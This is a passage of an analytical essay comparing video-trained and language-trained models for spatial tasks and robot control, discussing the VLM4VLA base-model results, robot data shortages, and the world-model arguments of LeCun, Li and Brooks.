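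The video model solved 16.75% of the ARC-AGI puzzles, which are about patterns of coloured squares, and Qwen solved 8.00%. The video model also did better at four of five games, including sudoku, but not at chess. That is probably because so many people have written about chess, which is what we would expect if Levine's argument is right.

The largest difference was in finding routes. The task was to connect two points on a grid, and this is how often each model drew an unbroken path:

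| Training examples | Video model | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 87.0% | 20.5% |
| 300 | 94.0% | 53.0% |
| 3,000 | 99.0% | 79.5% |

The video model did better with 100 examples than Qwen did with 3,000. The two were about equal on single-row patterns that change over time according to fixed rules, but the video model learned faster when the patterns were two-dimensional grids. Video training seems to give a model useful information about which things are next to each other.

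But the two models were given different input formats as well as different training. A picture shows directly which cells touch vertically, while a text grid doesn't, as we saw with the games of ARC-AGI-3, so some of the video model's advantage may come from the picture. Qwen also had to answer without reasoning first, and models that do reason have since scored far higher than both. CogVideoX's training also involved language, since it learned to make videos from written descriptions.

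The experiment is good evidence that video teaches spatial skills more efficiently than text. It doesn't refute Levine's main claim, because nobody has trained a model on video prediction and had it learn to do mathematics or write code.

### How a vision-language model controls a robot

Developers turn a vision-language model into a robot controller, called a vision-language-action model, by training it on demonstrations. In these, a person usually steers the robot while it records the camera picture and every movement. *VLM4VLA* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a very simple version of this method.

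The camera picture becomes visual tokens and an instruction such as "pick up the carrot" becomes text tokens, as in any vision-language model. An extra token follows them and can use information from both in each layer of the backbone. A small network then converts the extra token's final vector into the gripper's next few movements, including whether it should be open or closed. The robot carries out some or all of these movements, takes another picture and repeats the process.

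If the demonstrator's movement was $a$ and the model proposes $\hat{a}$, training minimises roughly

$$\|a^{\text{pos}} - \hat{a}^{\text{pos}}\|^2 + \text{BCE}(a^{\text{grip}}, \hat{a}^{\text{grip}}).$$

The first term grows as the proposed position moves away from the demonstrated one. The second, binary cross-entropy, penalises the model for opening the gripper when it should close, or the reverse. Other designs write movements as tokens, like words, or attach a larger separate network that generates the movements.

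The formula has no term for force, so a model can learn where the demonstrator's gripper went without learning how hard it pressed. Zhang and colleagues left out touch and joint positions to isolate what the vision-language model contributes, but many other controllers also rely mainly on cameras. Timing is also a problem. If the robot carries out several movements from one picture and a cup starts to slip after the first, the model can't detect the slip until the next picture.

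The vision-language model contributes knowledge of things the robot has never handled. In 2023, Google DeepMind's RT-2 succeeded 62% of the time on tasks with unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and rooms, while an earlier controller without a vision-language model managed 32%. RT-2 could also follow instructions that used ideas from the web, such as moving an object to the picture of a named celebrity. But its developers, Brohan and colleagues, wrote that web training gave the robot no new motions. It only applied movements from its demonstrations to new situations.

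### Does a stronger base model make a better robot?

Zhang and colleagues turned nine vision-language models into controllers with the same procedure and tested them in three simulators. Calvin measures how many of five consecutive tasks a robot completes, and the other two measure the share of attempts that succeed. Six of the nine are enough to see the pattern:

| Base model | Parameters | Calvin (out of 5) | SimplerEnv | Libero |
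|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 2.1 billion | 4.14 | 49.0% | 55.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 4.4 billion | 3.94 | 56.3% | 44.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 8.8 billion | 4.04 | 58.3% | 46.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 31.1 billion | 4.08 | 44.8% | 46.8% |
| PaliGemma-2 | 3.0 billion | 3.41 | 57.3% | 46.2% |
| Kosmos-2 | 1.7 billion | 3.10 | 60.4% | 55.0% |

On Calvin, models that were better at answering questions about pictures also controlled robots better. There was no clear relationship on SimplerEnv or Libero. Kosmos-2, the smallest model, came last on Calvin, first on SimplerEnv and a close second on Libero. Within the Qwen3-VL family, the smallest version did best on two of the three tests.

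Each SimplerEnv score comes from only 96 attempts, so a score near 50% has a standard error of about five points, and most of the differences in that column could be chance. Libero has 500 attempts per model, so the 2B version's lead there of nine points or more over the larger models in its family is less likely to be chance. Still, these results all come from fairly small models in simulation, so they don't rule out that a frontier model would control a robot better.

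Starting from random weights led to very poor results on Calvin and SimplerEnv, and starting from a vision-language model was clearly better. So some vision-language training is necessary, but more of it doesn't reliably help.

Even training on robot-related tasks apparently doesn't make a model better at controlling a robot. Zhang's team tested models trained to answer questions about distances, point at targets or judge recorded robot movements. One had improved by 60% on its own test, but nearly all of them controlled robots slightly worse than the models they came from.

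The vision encoder mattered much more. When the team froze it during robot training, Qwen2.5-VL-7B fell from 4.06 to 2.82 tasks on Calvin and PaliGemma-1 from 3.51 to 0.50. Freezing the word embeddings, the table that turns words into vectors, made little difference. Zhang and colleagues conclude that vision is the bottleneck and language isn't. The claim about vision is well supported, but the claim about language is weaker because word embeddings are a tiny part of language processing and the team still trained the rest of the backbone.

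A further experiment explains why the encoder needs retraining. The obvious reason would be that simulated pictures look unlike photographs. So the team first trained Qwen3-VL-4B to predict robot movements from real pictures, then built a controller from it with the encoder frozen:

| Preparation on real robot pictures | SimplerEnv |
|---|---|
| None | 27.6% |
| Language backbone only | 28.0% |
| Language backbone and vision encoder | 45.7% |

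Training the backbone on movements did not help while the encoder stayed the same. The encoder had learned to keep details that help answer questions, but controlling a gripper requires other details, such as the exact position of an edge.

### Video-trained controllers and the shortage of data

A video generator may be a better starting point for robot control than a model that answers questions, because it has already learned to predict how things move, such as what happens when a hand pushes a cup. The robot data only has to teach it which commands produce that motion. *mimic-video* (2025) reports that this approach needed about a tenth as much robot data as a comparable vision-language-action model. NVIDIA's DreamZero, described in *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (2026), predicts video and movements together. In tests on real robots, it generalised to new tasks and places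 more than twice as well as leading language-based controllers.

Developers of a new method have an incentive to make it look good, and these models differ from their rivals in more than the base model. But the results agree with Acuaviva's finding that video training needs fewer examples for spatial tasks. They also suggest that the next gains in robotics could come from better video models, in which case a breakthrough in mathematics would be a poor predictor of those gains. These controllers still use language for their instructions.

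Every approach is limited by the shortage of robot data. Physical Intelligence, the company Levine co-founded, trained its π0.5 controller partly on about 400 hours of mobile robots doing housework. In November 2025 another company, Generalist AI, announced that it had collected 270,000 hours of manipulation data. That is far more, but reading 15 trillion tokens of text aloud at 170 words a minute would take roughly a billion hours, about 4,000 times the length of Generalist's data. The comparison is rough, because an hour of robot movement and an hour of speech contain different kinds of information.

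Text was also free on the internet, whereas someone has to pay for nearly every hour of robot data. Self-driving had the same problem, which may be one reason it progressed so much more slowly than software. Video of people at work is a cheaper substitute, but it doesn't record the forces in their hands.

### Does physical skill need a different kind of training?

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of convolutional networks, thinks that scaling up language models is a dead end. He favours world models, which learn to predict how a scene will change, including in response to an action. He often compares a language model with a four-year-old, who has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the optic nerves carry two megabytes per second, the child has received

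$$16{,}000 \times 3{,}600 \times 2 \times 10^6 \approx 1.2 \times 10^{14} \text{ bytes}$$

through the eyes alone, about as much data as a large language model reads in training. The child learns to clear a table from it and the language model doesn't.

LeCun's best experimental evidence is V-JEPA 2, which he and colleagues at Meta released in June 2025. It learned from more than a million hours of internet video by predicting missing parts as abstract vectors instead of pixels. After further training on less than 62 hours of robot recordings, it could plan how robot arms should pick up and put down objects in two laboratories that weren't in its training data. That is very little robot data, but the tasks were simple, and the robot needed pictures of the goal instead of spoken instructions.

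The result also weakens the comparison with the child. V-JEPA 2 trained on a million hours of video, over 60 times as long as a four-year-old has been awake, and it still can't clear a table. The amount of visual data therefore can't explain the difference. Acting on things and seeing the result may matter more, or the child may have a better learning algorithm, as Erdil argues.

Fei-Fei Li, who led the creation of ImageNet, calls language models "wordsmiths in the dark" (quoted in Surya's post on world models) because, in her view, they write fluently about a physical world they have not experienced. In late 2025 she argued that multimodal models were often no better than chance at estimating distance, orientation and size. Models have improved since, but their trouble with depth on HSS supports her argument. Her company, World Labs, sells Marble, which generates three-dimensional environments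 from text. A convincing environment is useful for training robots, but it isn't yet evidence that the model that generated it can control a robot.

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner, argues in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025) that robots won't learn dexterity from video, because dexterity depends on touch. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors. In an experiment he cites, a person lit a match in a few seconds, then took about four times as long with numbed fingertips, despite seeing perfectly well. He adds that speech and image recognition succeeded after engineers had spent decades learning how to capture sound and pictures, and that nobody has done the same for touch.

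The match-lighting example is good evidence that people rely on touch, but a robot might be able to do the same task without it. Camera-based robots already fold laundry, which is somewhat surprising given Brooks's argument. The argument is more convincing for tasks where the hand hides the object or where slightly too much force breaks it.

Physical Intelligence's robot control model, π0.5, supports the view that language-based models carry over to robot control. In 2025 it tidied kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data. When the company removed web data from the training, the robot became much worse at following instructions about unfamiliar objects. This supports, in real homes, what RT-2 suggested about the value of a vision-language base. However, the robot was slow and made mistakes, and it learned its movements from robot data.

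The company then let robots practise. *A VLA That Learns From Experience* (2025) describes a controller that improved through its own attempts and corrections from people. On some of the hardest tasks, such as making espresso, it more than doubled the number it completed in a given time. The controller was a language-based model, but it became more skilful through practice on a robot.

Levine therefore partly agrees with both sides. He told Dwarkesh Patel that Physical Intelligence aims to build foundation models for robots, and those models start from vision-language models, even though he argues in his essay that text gives a model only the shadow of human intelligence. These positions are compatible if a robot gets common sense from language and skill from its own experience.

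Google DeepMind, NVIDIA and xAI all work on world models, but most of the money goes to language models, and Quartz describes world models as "a side bet" by comparison. Slow progress in world models is therefore weak evidence against LeCun and Li. A fairer experiment would give a language-based and a video-based controller the same computation and robot data, then test both on tasks that need touch and on tasks that need common sense.
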